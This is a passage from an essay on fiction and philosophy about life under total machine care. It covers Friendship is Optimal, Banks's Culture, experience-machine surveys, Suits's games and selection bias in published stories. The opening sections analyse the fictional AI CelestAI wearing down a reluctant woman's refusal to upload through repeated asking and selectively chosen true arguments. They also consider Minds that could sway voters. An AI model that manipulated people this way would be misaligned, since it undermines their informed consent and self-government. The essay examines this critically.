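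CelestAI can also keep asking, and one yes is enough because an uploaded person can't return to their body. Suppose a woman is so firmly against uploading that there is only a 1 per cent chance she would say yes on any given day. If CelestAI asks every day for a year, and each day is independent of the others, the chance that she refuses every time is 0.99^365, or about 2.6 per cent. She therefore has about a 97 per cent chance of uploading within the year.

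Two changes would help her. If CelestAI had to get her consent on ten consecutive days, her occasional weak moments would almost never be enough. If uploaded people could come back, a weak moment would do her much less harm. But a waiting period protects her only against her own changes of mood, and does little against a persuader that can change her settled opinion.

People defend themselves against persuasion by checking the facts, asking a friend, or noticing that a salesman is hurrying them. These defences work because the salesman isn't much cleverer than his customers and can't predict what the friend will say. CelestAI could get the woman to agree without lying, by choosing which true things to tell her.

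Good doctors also know more than their patients and often persuade them, and few people think this spoils the patients' consent. One difference is that a doctor recommends an operation to some patients and advises others against it. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that an operation would be good for you. If your doctor recommends it in 90 per cent of the cases where it would help and 10 per cent of those where it wouldn't, her recommendation should raise your estimate to about 79 per cent (0.27 divided by 0.34). CelestAI recommends uploading to everyone, so its recommendation shouldn't change your estimate of whether uploading would be good for you. Its arguments might still be good, but you would have to judge them without its help, and it chose them because they would persuade you.

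CelestAI's defenders can say that the woman will be happy in Equestria, the ponies' country, and glad that she went. They may well be right, because CelestAI exists to satisfy her values. The only remaining complaint is that it treated her refusal as an obstacle. A hedonist would not count this as a complaint, but it matters more to people who side with Mill.

A fan's post, *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), objects that nobody has built an AI with a single fixed goal like CelestAI's, which makes the story less plausible as a forecast. But the problem with consent could arise without such an AI. A company that earned a fee for each upload and used a very persuasive program to phone people would have much the same reason to keep calling.

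### Why Banks thinks the Culture is good

The people of the Culture are at least as comfortable as anyone in Cyberspace. Banks's essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994) describes about thirty trillion people who live in good health for three and a half to four centuries. The Minds, artificial intelligences far beyond human ability, run the great ships and many of the habitats. Machines below the level of consciousness do the dull work, and what people do is "indistinguishable from play, or a hobby".

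Banks adds that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory". People can refuse the genetic improvements that nearly everyone has. Most choose to die eventually, because they think death gives shape to life, but some prefer biological immortality, and others have themselves copied into machines or stored until something interesting happens. They can change sex over about a year by wanting to, and release drugs into their own blood at will. They can also renounce the Culture for another civilisation, but they then lose the Culture's technology, and the Culture watches them to make sure they don't set themselves up as gods. When the Culture voted to go to war, whole ships and habitats that disagreed declared themselves neutral, and many never rejoined.

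The way people use these freedoms also shows when something is wrong in the Culture. Banks argues that if it treated women worse than men, more and more people would become men, until the pressure for change was strong enough to put things right. If most people spent most of their time drugged, everybody would know that reality needed improving. This is a clever partial answer to the problem of adaptive preferences, because it relies on what people do when they have other options, not just on whether they say they are content. But it detects only unhappiness that people act on, so it would have missed the passengers on the Axiom, who weren't trying to get up.

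The Culture is also much sturdier than Forster's Machine. Each of its largest ships holds all of the civilisation's knowledge and can do anything the rest of the civilisation can do, so no single breakdown would be fatal.

The Culture's democracy is shakier. Anyone may call a vote on anything, and everyone affected by it, human or machine, has one vote. But machines usually carry out the results, and on a starship, Banks says, even the most arrogant Mind will "at least pretend to listen" to its guests. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, says that the Minds govern, and finds dark places in an otherwise liberal utopia. The Minds could presumably talk the voters into almost anything, as CelestAI could. But they have no quota of people to convert and enjoy finding things out for their own sake, so their advice is more like a doctor's. The voters' protection therefore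 depends on the Minds' character, which the citizens have to hope won't change.

### The problem with the Minds

In *Amputation of Destiny*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) calls Banks's utopia "the one to beat". He accepts its comforts but objects that its people face no real challenges apart from games, never grow much wiser in four hundred years, and ask a Mind whenever they want something. His main objection is that the Minds have taken the leading role in humanity's story.

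Yudkowsky compares the Minds with Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children are supposed to save Narnia from the White Witch, but Aslan musters the army and defeats her, so the children contribute little to the victory. Yudkowsky then asks his readers whether they would prefer the Culture as it is or a Culture with the same wealth, health and freedom but no Minds. He expects someone to reply that the wealth is impossible without the Minds, and says that anyone who replies this way has admitted that the Minds are a drawback people accept to get the wealth. This is his own use of the method of difference, and it works whether or not anyone could build the second Culture.

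Banks recognises the difficulty in the essay, where he writes that people "hate to feel exploited, but they also hate to feel useless". His first remedy is to let people supervise machines as much as they want. The second is Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations and tries to improve them. Its good works let everybody else in the Culture feel "vicariously useful".

Yudkowsky thinks neither is good enough. Any Mind could do the supervising better and almost instantly. Good works can't justify the Culture's way of life forever, because it might run out of people to rescue, and a life worth living shouldn't need an excuse. He would either keep superintelligent machines out of people's way or change people's emotions so that they didn't need to be needed. He would also let people grow gradually into Minds themselves.

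His readers found weak points in this. One asked what would happen when the first person grew into a Mind and overshadowed everyone else again. The reader said it would be "an odd moral stance" to hold her back because the others weren't ready. Another argued that the Culture's people do need the Minds to protect them from the occasional human who wants to rule. That is a good reason to have Minds, but it doesn't give the humans anything to do.

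The same reader argued from economics that the Minds should still gain from human work, because even a country that is worse at making everything can profitably trade with a better one. A third reader worked through an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a person can make one widget or one gadget. The Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, and the person gives up only one, so the person should make widgets. But if the matter in a person could go into a second Mind, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, whereas a Mind and a person together can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Even if the Culture has matter to spare, the person contributes only one widget in 501 and is unlikely to feel needed.

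Banks's remedies look weak. Contact is a small part of the Culture, most citizens rarely meet one of its ships, and feeling useful through other people's work isn't the same as being useful. But Yudkowsky's phrase about main characters sets a very high standard. Hardly anyone alive today has a leading role in the story of the species, and most people's lives don't seem worthless for lack of one. Most people matter to a few others, and that remains possible in the Culture. People there still bring up children in large, loose households with plenty of aunts and uncles, and a Mind wouldn't be one of those relatives even if it were better at raising children.

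### The harms that are left

The table compares the three works on the six harms.

| Harm | Prime Intellect | CelestAI | The Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Nobody chose the Change, and nobody can die for good | No force, but refusing becomes ruinous | Little, apart from guarding the violent |
| Altered minds | Needs permission, except perhaps to save a life | Steers people's beliefs until they consent | People alter themselves |
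| Lost capacity | Little sign of it in Caroline | Depends on what each person values | People are healthier and cleverer than we are |
| A system that can fail | One crash may end everything | Every uploaded person depends on one machine | Many Minds, each able to rebuild the rest |
| Isolation | Only for those who want it | Friendship is part of the goal | Most people live in groups |
| Obsolescence | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Banks's own account of the ships |

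Obsolescence is the only one of the six that is plainly present in all three. Banks says humans on the Culture's ships have a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The Culture has so little of the other five that anyone who still dislikes it probably objects to obsolescence or distrusts the Minds.

A machine can still coerce people without open force. CelestAI never uses force, but its people may have less real choice than Caroline, whom Prime Intellect treats with some respect once it has made her immortal. Both machines are also dreadful for anyone their makers forgot to consider. Prime Intellect switches the aliens off, and TV Tropes raises the question of what happened to the inhabitants of planets that CelestAI harvested for resources.

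### Readers who would say yes

Some readers of *Friendship Is Optimal* took it for wish-fulfilment, and other people had to explain to them that it was meant as cosmic horror. TV Tropes lists this as misaimed fandom, but those readers may not have misread it by much. They noticed that the uploaded people get what they value, and judged that this outweighed how those people came to agree to uploading. A post titled *Friendship is Optimal* on the forum of the Eldraeverse, another fictional setting, calls the story's humans absurdly lucky compared with what most careless builders of such machines could expect, but still favours "rather tighter consent rules".

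The Culture has more admirers. In the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*, Banks has the hero make the case against it. Horza is a secret agent who fights the Culture because he thinks it will drain life of meaning. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) describes how his prejudices against machine intelligence wear away until he realises that he has been on the wrong side.

Even Williams, who gave Caroline six hundred years of misery in a world without death or want, thinks we need such machines. He writes in his commentary that humanity can't stop breeding or paving over forests, and has reached the limit of what its own values "can sanely handle".

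## Is a life in which nothing depends on you a worse life?

Banks gave the people of the Culture health, company and freedom, and still worried that they would feel useless. The stories imply an argument for sharing his worry. Some of the best things in life come only to people who make an effort or are needed by someone else. Total machine care takes those things away because it makes effort unnecessary and leaves nobody needing anyone, and no amount of pleasure can make up for the loss.

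A hedonist would say that effort and being needed are valuable only for the pleasure they bring. A keen chess player might say that an effort can be worth making even if it isn't necessary. The claim about pleasure also goes further than the rest of the argument. A woman who emigrates to a richer country may miss her old friends for the rest of her life and still be right to have gone. Total care could likewise deprive people of something valuable and still leave them better off.

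### The experience machine and the result machine

Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any experiences they like, is the usual test of whether anything matters besides how life feels. He proposed it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and thought most people would refuse to plug in. *Experience machine*, a set of online notes, lists three reasons he gave: we want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a deeper reality.

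The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument from people's refusal to enter the machine as an inference to the best explanation. If most people refuse when nothing else is at stake, the best explanation may be that reality matters in itself. Their refusal doesn't prove that reality is good for them, just as the popularity of money doesn't prove that everyone ought to want it.

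Unlike people in Nozick's experience machine, the passengers in *WALL-E* have a real ship and real friends. Nozick's result machine is closer to total care. It brings about in the world whatever you would have brought about yourself. If a humanoid mends the Underhills' kitchen door, the family has a sound door to use, and the only thing missing is that Underhill didn't mend it. According to the notes, Nozick found such machines disturbing because they live our lives for us. Researchers have mostly surveyed people about the experience machine, though, so their results bear on machine care only indirectly.

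### Love of reality, or of the life one has

People might refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine simply because they prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by reversing Nozick's question. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine, and to say whether they wanted to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent chose reality when they were told nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

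The Monaco figure is the most surprising, because half of those students turned down a life that was both real and wealthy. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. He still defends that explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

But *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports that only 24 students answered each version, so the gap between 54 and 50 per cent is a single student. The prison result is also weak evidence of attachment, because someone who values reality highly might still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. Leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone you have ever known, and the philosopher Basil Smith argued in 2011 that this loss could explain some of what looks like attachment to the present state.

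Dan Weijers later found that other people do make a large difference. He asked 140 Americans whether accepting a permanent place in a machine would be the best thing for them, and 42 per cent said yes. When he told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68 per cent said yes, although they would meet only simulations of the people they loved.

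In his main study, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he tried to remove the distortions from Nozick's case one by one. He first gave Nozick's own scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality. About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as fearing that the machine wouldn't work properly. Others said they had responsibilities to other people.

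Weijers wrote a new case about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now live permanently in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Of the 77 students who read this version, 54.5 per cent thought the machine would be best for him.

The share favouring the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and Boris's. Weijers attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to making the choice for a stranger, and 12 to Boris having no single present state to preserve. So attachment to the present seems to influence the choice, but less than De Brigard's work suggests, even if choosing for a stranger also weakens that attachment.

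But Boris would enjoy himself far more in the machine, and people who value reality can still think he should give it up for that much pleasure. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people online to choose one for Boris, and 73 chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland left out the option of calling the lives equal, and that anyone who thinks there is the slightest chance that reality matters should choose it when the lives are equally happy. Rowland did ask for reasons, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

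The two Boris studies are compatible. Nearly everyone thinks contact with reality is worth something, and about half of Weijers's students would give it up for a much more enjoyable life. These results count against hedonism, but also against the claim that pleasure can never make up for losing that contact.

Weijers also ran a version in 2011 that bears on self-government. In it, Weijers told students that people in the machine really made their own decisions, whereas in the later version they only felt as if they did. Of the 124 students who read the earlier wording, 60 per cent favoured the machine, compared with 54.5 per cent for the later one. A difference that small could easily be chance. Perhaps the students cared little about making real decisions, or read too quickly to notice that detail.

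The study closest to total care may be one from a Chinese university in 2021, which the Encyclopedia describes. Inglis imagined every sentient being connected to a machine that supplies pure pleasure, like a permanent dose of heroin, and asked people whether this was a good future to aim for. Only 5.3 per cent said yes. But they may have pictured boredom or drug addicts, and the machine removes friendship, thought and activity at once.

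A better survey for this purpose would describe two equally happy women, both living in the real world among friends. One brings her neighbours medicine they would otherwise go without, while the other's neighbours get theirs from a machine. If most people preferred the first life, the researcher could describe the second woman as happier and happier until they changed their minds. The extra happiness required would show roughly how much they valued being needed.

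### The right amount of help

Attachment to the present may also distort what people think about machine care. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable power than others. Researchers offered both groups six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable power chose to keep what they had, and only 5.7 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable service, 58 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent wanted the better one.

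Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias applies to anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would be bad overall. If that person thinks decreasing it would also be bad, they have to explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. Most quantities can take many values, and few of those are better than the values just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence, where critics who don't want people to be cleverer rarely want them to be less clever either.

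Most readers who dread the humanoids own a washing machine and would hate to lose it. If they also think any more machine help would be bad, they need to explain why the current amount is best. Forster's first readers could have said that the amount they had was best in 1909, when few British homes had electric light.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to meet this challenge. One is to argue that evolution has already fitted us to the present value, as it has probably fitted the size of our hearts to our bodies. That argument works badly for machine help, because humans evolved without household machines, and if anything it supports having less help. Another is to point to the harm done by the change itself. The humanoids ruin Underhill's business, but that happens once, while the benefits of their help would last. The risk of collapse is a better reason, and Forster depicts such a collapse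 vividly.

Some people can pass the test by wanting less help. Bostrom and Ord allow that the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, may pass because he would like parents to have less control over their children than they have now. Tocqueville could probably pass too, since he wanted citizens to take work back from their government.

Bostrom and Ord also say in a footnote that the reversal test is less conclusive about very large changes, so it is weaker when applied to total care than to a new kitchen appliance. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think. Someone can want more help than we have now and still believe that handing over everything would be a mistake.

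An invented example shows how a life in which nothing depends on you could be worse, and how little that might matter. Suppose a woman has 100 tasks. The least unpleasant causes her 1 unit of misery, the next causes 2, and so on up to 100. Being needed is worth 20 units to her for each task. If she hands over the 80 tasks that cause more than 20 units of misery, she is 3,240 units better off. If machines then take the last 20 as well, she loses 190 units, so total care is a mistake. But she is still 3,050 units better off than she would be with no help.

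The totals change if being needed for nothing is much worse than being needed for a little. If losing her last task took another 4,000 units from her total, because she would no longer matter to anyone, total care would be worse than no help. The stories suggest a sudden loss of this kind, but they rarely show a life in which machines do nine-tenths of the work, so they give no reason to think the loss comes all at once.

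Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, is a stronger challenge to people who like the present balance. Suppose a crop disease doubles the work of growing food, and engineers build machines to do the extra work, so farmers are as busy as before. Years later the disease dies out, and keeping the machines would leave the farmers with less to do than they had originally. Surely nobody would spread the disease again to keep them occupied. But then it seems the machines would have been worth building even if the crops had never failed. If this happened enough times, the farmers would have no necessary work left, and it is hard to say which disease people should have preserved to prevent this.

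A farmer could stop using a machine more easily than people could undo the gene therapy in Bostrom and Ord's example, which permanently offsets brain damage from a poison in the water. Undoing the therapy would take more poison or surgery, but a farmer who missed his work could turn off the machine and plough a field himself. This wouldn't be absurd, since plenty of people who live near supermarkets grow vegetables. But he would be ploughing for pleasure, and a life of such projects may or may not be as good as one in which somebody needed the crop.

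### Three things that necessary work can provide

Necessary work can give a person achievements, make her useful to others, and let her run her own life. Each of these goods can exist without the others, though people who worry about total care tend to treat them as one.

Achievement is probably the easiest to keep. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult, competent process that ends in a product. Competence means, roughly, understanding what you are doing well enough that the result is no accident. She admits it is strange for difficulty to add value, since we usually avoid it. She explains this with perfectionism, the view that it is good to exercise distinctively human capacities well. The student essay *Agents and Achievement* explains that difficulty exercises the will and competence exercises reason.

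On this account, an achievement need not be useful to anyone. Climbing a mountain counts even if a cable car goes to the top, and so does Caroline's 186-day canoe voyage in Williams's novel. But a caring machine could spoil achievements by helping too much. The philosopher John Danaher's blog post *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) gives the example of a rich young man whose success seems phoney to people because he got his lucrative job at his father's best friend's hedge fund. Someone whose machine quietly prevents all her failures would be in a similar position, and could achieve something only if the machine allowed her to fail.

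Bradford's view has trouble with difficulty that a person adds on purpose. Underhill could mend his door with one hand tied behind his back, which would take more effort and exercise his will more, but that seems a silly way to improve his life. Dunkle's *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) claims to handle needless difficulty better by explaining the value of difficulty through competition. If all necessary work disappeared, every remaining difficulty would be needless in some sense, so a defender of life under machine care has to say why some difficulties are worth taking on.

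Being useful to others doesn't have to be difficult. A blood donor only has to lie still, and a stranger can give directions to the station in a few seconds. They are useful because somebody gets something he needs and would otherwise have lacked. Total care removes this kind of usefulness by definition. It may leave another kind, because people sometimes want a particular person to do something. A girl in a school play wants her father in the audience, and a machine can't take his place.

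Being useful seems to be good when people have needs, but that doesn't make it good that they have them, so it is awkward to regret losing the kind of usefulness that total care removes. Aurora Underhill was useful to Sledge because he was sick, alone and nearly penniless. To wish for that opportunity back is to wish for somebody like him to collapse in the street. Similarly, a doctor who devoted her life to treating malaria might feel lost if it vanished, and that would be a real misfortune for her, but it would be no reason to bring the disease back.

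Self-government means that a person decides how her life goes and her decisions take effect. It doesn't require that her life be difficult or that anyone need her, so a rich widow with no job and no dependants may have more of it than a busy surgeon. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" destroy self-government by taking away people's control of their own kitchens. The improved Axiom, which passengers can leave whenever they like, restores much of their self-government. But people also govern themselves together, and a passenger who arranges every detail of her own day may have no say in where the ship goes.

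### What games can replace

The best reply to the stories' argument is that people can choose to do difficult things when nothing forces them to. Bernard Suits made the case in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue whose hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer who wants the ball in the hole could carry it there, but she accepts rules that make her hit it with a club, because those rules make golf possible.

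Suits then imagines a utopia in which machines supply every need on request. A man named John Striver grows bored and decides to build a house. He could have one immediately, but he chooses a slower method because he wants the activity of building, and this makes carpentry a game. William Seeker does the same with science, working out answers that he could look up. Suits concludes that people who didn't have to do anything would play games, and that this would be an ideal life.

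In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), Danaher expects machines to make humans obsolete in most kinds of work and thinks people should welcome this, because many jobs are bad for those who do them. He also worries that automation will cut the link between what people do and the good results they see around them. People could try to keep up by merging with machines, but he is more attracted to what he calls a virtual utopia, in which they give up competing and put their energy into games and other pursuits with little at stake. He argues that they could still develop skills, virtues and friendships.

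In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom describes shallow redundancy, in which machines can do everyone's paid work. People would still have plenty of reasons to act, because they would have to exercise to stay fit, study to learn a language and bring up their own children. Under deep redundancy, machines would offer a better way to do those things too. A drug could keep you fit without exercise, some future technology might put the language straight into your brain, and a robot might be a more patient parent than you.

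People could still play games under deep redundancy, because rules can forbid any shortcut. A runner can agree to race without performance-enhancing drugs, as she now agrees to race without a bicycle. But people often say they play tennis to keep fit or meet friends, and they would need another reason if a pill could keep them fit and a machine could arrange the meetings. The difficulty of the game would then have to be valuable in itself, as Bradford thinks it is.

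Chess gives some reason for optimism. A computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and machines have since become far stronger than any human player. Yet people still study the game for years, and crowds still follow matches between players whom a program could beat. So knowing that a machine could do better doesn't by itself spoil an achievement. But chess players have other things in their lives, so we can't tell from them what it would be like to have only games.

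Games do less to restore usefulness. A doubles player needs her partner, and a choir needs altos. The need is more than pretence, since the others would be disappointed if a player or singer stayed at home. But they need her only because they have agreed to want a human being, and they could stop needing her by changing the rules. If friends agreed to eat only what they had cooked for one another, they would depend on one another for dinner, but only until someone was hungry enough to ask a machine for food. Keeping the dependence real would mean refusing to feed that person, which is a lot to ask just to make the cook feel important.

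Bostrom thinks some purposes might survive even deep redundancy, such as keeping up a tradition or honouring a dead relative, because particular people have to carry them out. A granddaughter who has a robot clean a grave still has to pay her respects herself. Such occasions, like the one with the father in the audience, may matter more to most people than anything they do at work. They still wouldn't satisfy the captain in *WALL-E*, who wanted to help a planet in trouble.

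Games can't restore self-government, because people need some of it before they can play. Suits's players take on their obstacles voluntarily, but Underhill couldn't have chosen to make a game of carpentry because the humanoids had taken away his tools. At most, games give people who are already fairly free some practice in running things together. Members of a chess club elect a treasurer and argue about the rules, though Tocqueville wanted citizens' associations to do more than that.

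Suits ends his own book with the strongest objection to his utopia. His Grasshopper has a vision in which the Strivers and Seekers decide that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. They tell themselves that houses built by people are better than houses made by machines, and that solved scientific problems need solving again. They persuade everyone else, treat the computers as enemies and finally ban them. Carpentry and science then become necessary, and people forget that they were ever games. In this vision, people would rather create real needs than admit that nobody needs their work. Suits offers no evidence that they would.

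### The hedonist's answer

A hedonist thinks Suits's utopians lack nothing as long as they enjoy their lives. If they enjoy carpentry, it is good for them, and if believing that somebody needs the house makes it more enjoyable, the belief is useful. The hedonist can also explain why so many people feel that something is missing. Effort and helping others have usually led to pleasure, so people have learned to want them for their own sake, and they keep wanting them even in imaginary cases where the pleasure comes without them. The Encyclopedia credits Matthew Silverstein with a strong form of this idea, in which the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires.

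That explanation is plausible for some preferences, but even if people first came to love their friends because friendship was pleasant, it doesn't follow that only the pleasure matters now. The Encyclopedia also points out that most people who consider Nozick's machine prefer the option with less pleasure. A hedonist who says these people are secretly pursuing pleasure has to appeal to unconscious desires that nobody has demonstrated.

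Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest a simpler source of error. When people compare a life in reality with an identical one in a machine, they may prefer the real life because it helps others, and so mistake a morally better life for one that is better for the person living it. Readers could easily make this mistake about Aurora. They admire her for taking Sledge in, but that doesn't mean they envy her life, and on her husband's income the heart medicine must have been a worry. The suggestion is much weaker against the view that achievement makes a life better, since many people envy a solitary climber even though her climbing helps nobody.

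### The charwoman's heaven

People who have spent their lives doing necessary work often take a different view of a life in which nothing depends on them. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), John Maynard Keynes quotes an epitaph that an old charwoman supposedly wrote for herself. She tells her friends not to mourn, because she is "going to do nothing for ever and ever". She expects music in heaven but looks forward to leaving the singing to others. Keynes feared that idleness would suit only the few people who can sing.

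She had plenty of what people need, according to the stories. Her employers depended on her, and scrubbing floors well for forty years is difficult enough to count as an achievement on Bradford's account. But she had no say in whether to do it. Someone who has to work to eat can't take much comfort in being needed, and people who praise necessary work have often had servants to do the dullest part of it. Forster lived partly on a legacy from his great-aunt. Privilege can't fully explain the stories, though, because Jack Williamson grew up on a poor homestead in New Mexico and knew what work machines would have spared his family.

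The statistician Hans Rosling used to tell audiences about the day his parents bought their first washing machine. His grandmother, who had heated water over a wood fire and washed by hand for seven children, watched the entire cycle. A reader who worries about the humanoids in "With Folded Hands" should be able to explain what she lost. She could give up the laundry and still have a family who wanted her there. Rosling's mother used the time to take him to the library, where she borrowed books for both of them, and he still needed somebody to read to him.

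## Do stories need people to struggle?

Hans Rosling's grandmother makes a good anecdote because she had washed by hand for so long before the washing machine came. It would be much harder to write a novel about her grandchildren's laundry. A sceptic could argue from this difference that writers show total machine care going wrong because care that goes right leaves them no story to tell, so its failure in fiction is poor evidence that it would fail in reality.

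Writers, editors and readers can each filter out calm stories about machine care. People under machine care have few unmet wants, so the writer has to find trouble elsewhere. Forster broke the Machine, Stanton sent the passengers a visitor, and Roger Williams chose a heroine who hates being immortal. Banks usually set his novels at the edges of the Culture, among its agents and enemies. If somebody writes a calm story, an editor may reject it, or readers may forget it after it is published. Hardly any calm stories would then survive, even if the care were wonderful.

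### Toothache and happiness

George Orwell made much the same complaint about utopias in "Can Socialists Be Happy?", which he published in *Tribune* at Christmas 1943 under the name John Freeman. He thought every attempt to describe permanent happiness had failed, and that Heaven was as great a flop as Utopia, although writers had described Hell convincingly. He shared Wells's wish to abolish war, dirt and overwork, but doubted that anyone wanted to live in the clean, sensible world that Wells put in their place. He also mentioned Bruegel's 1567 painting of the Land of the Sluggard, which looks a good deal like the Axiom in *WALL-E*. In it, three fat men lie asleep while boiled eggs and roast pork come up to be eaten.

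The Cratchits, the poor family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, are convincingly happy over their Christmas dinner because for once they have enough to eat. Orwell concluded that human beings can't describe happiness, or perhaps even imagine it, except in terms of contrast.

People may be able to enjoy lasting happiness even if they can't describe it, so life under machine care might be splendid and still make a dull book. But if people can't be happy without contrast, machines that removed every hardship would also remove the pleasure of relief. Orwell's best comparison supports only the claim about description. He writes that nearly all creators of utopias resemble a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. The man is wrong about happiness, but he should still see a dentist. A year later he will have stopped noticing his teeth, and it would be foolish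 to want the pain back just because nobody could write an interesting chapter about life without it.

In *Serious Stories*, an essay on why utopias are dull to read about, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the critic of Banks's Minds, doubts the stronger claim. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and he has never heard that mild pleasures become intolerable to them. He offers this only as an impression. People who can't feel a burn can still feel grief and boredom, so they may have plenty to contrast with pleasure.

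### What writers and audiences reward

Writers believe that stories need trouble. Yudkowsky quotes the novelist Orson Scott Card, who says that "stories are about people's pain", and Jack Bickham, who taught that every scene must end in disaster. As a child, Yudkowsky couldn't write fiction because he kept making things go well for his characters. But the criteria for the best story differ from those for the best life. Yudkowsky points out that most of us haven't recently been shot at by assassins, and our lives don't seem emptier for it.

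In *Narrative reversals and story success*, Knight, Rocklage and Bart (2024) looked for evidence that audiences agree with the manuals. They took the subtitles of 3,713 films, mostly from 1990 to 2022, and scored the words from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They averaged the scores over five-minute stretches and used an algorithm to find where the trend switched between rising and falling. The average film had about 14 of these reversals. The researchers did much the same with 19,339 television episodes, 8,663 novels from Project Gutenberg and 1,133 fundraising appeals on GoFundMe.

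Stories with more and larger reversals did better in all four groups. The researchers estimate that going from the fewest reversals to the most would raise a film's IMDb rating by about 1.4 stars, roughly as much as adding $40 million to its budget. For novels, the same change would increase downloads by about 110 per cent.

But these are the extremes. Taken alone, the reversals explain about 2 per cent of the variation in film ratings and in downloads of novels, and 0.3 per cent of the variation in ratings of television episodes. Knight and colleagues say they can't prove that the reversals cause the success. They could also study only released films, while the sceptic's claim is partly about films that nobody made.

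One of their control variables, how positive a story's wording was, is more directly relevant to contented people. When the researchers held other features constant, a film whose wording was one standard deviation more positive than average scored about 0.19 stars lower. More positive wording also went with lower ratings for television and fewer downloads for novels. This partly supports the sceptic, because cheerful talk seems to make a story less popular.

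But a reversal can be a turn for the better, and the machines don't have to cause the trouble for the results to apply. A love affair on the Axiom that went wrong and then right would also provide reversals. Yudkowsky suggests that a story may need only striving, and no pain. He thinks someone might test this, but Knight and colleagues didn't, because counting positive and negative words can't distinguish a character who strives from one to whom things merely happen.

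### What one story is worth

If editors prefer stories about trouble, those stories are more likely to reach readers, and this selection effect would distort what readers see. Suppose machine care would in fact be fine, but a hundred writers who know little about it write fifty gloomy drafts and fifty cheerful ones. If editors buy 40 per cent of the gloomy drafts and 10 per cent of the cheerful ones, readers see twenty gloomy stories and five cheerful ones. So 80 per cent of the published stories show care as bad, although half the writers thought it was good.

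If machine care really would be bad, and 83 of the writers were insightful enough to see it, the same editors would publish about 33 gloomy stories and fewer than two cheerful ones. About 95 per cent of published stories would then show care as bad.

A reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that total machine care is bad, then reads a gloomy story about it. If 95 per cent of published stories would be gloomy when care was bad and 80 per cent when it was fine, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent. If only 20 per cent would be gloomy when care was fine, the same story raises it to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83 per cent. The story is weaker evidence in the first case because the reader would probably have come across a gloomy one even if care was fine.

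The editors cause much of the loss. If the reader had found a gloomy draft before any editor saw it, the chance would have risen to 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.50), or about 62 per cent. If the writers knew no more than anyone else about how machine care would turn out, they would write as many gloomy drafts whether it turned out well or badly, and the story would provide no evidence.

In this example, a cheerful story is stronger evidence than a gloomy one. Cheerful stories make up 5 per cent of what readers see if machine care is bad and 20 per cent if it is fine, so reading one should lower a reader's estimate that care is bad from 50 per cent to 20 per cent. It would take about eight gloomy stories to raise it back to 50. Treating Banks's Culture novels as equally strong evidence that machine care is fine assumes that he would have been much less likely to write them if it were bad. He wanted to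 imagine a society he would like to live in, and he might have done so either way.

Counting gloomy stories can also mislead a reader. Ten of them would raise the reader's 50 per cent to about 85 per cent if the writers had each made up their minds independently, but writers read each other's work. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of ideas about evolving machines, describes "The Machine", a 1935 story that John W. Campbell published as Don A. Stuart. In the story, a machine meets all the basic needs of a human-like race, who grow stupid and helpless and worship it as a god, until it decides to leave the planet for their own good. The history compares their decline with those in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) and Forster's "The Machine Stops".

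Campbell had written this kind of story himself before he became the editor who chose which others *Astounding*'s readers would see. He bought "With Folded Hands" and asked for a sequel. If ten such stories all descend from one, they are little more evidence than that one. But Campbell didn't reject every story that favored the machines. He also published "The Evitable Conflict", in which Asimov lets the machines' defender win.

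### A witness or an argument

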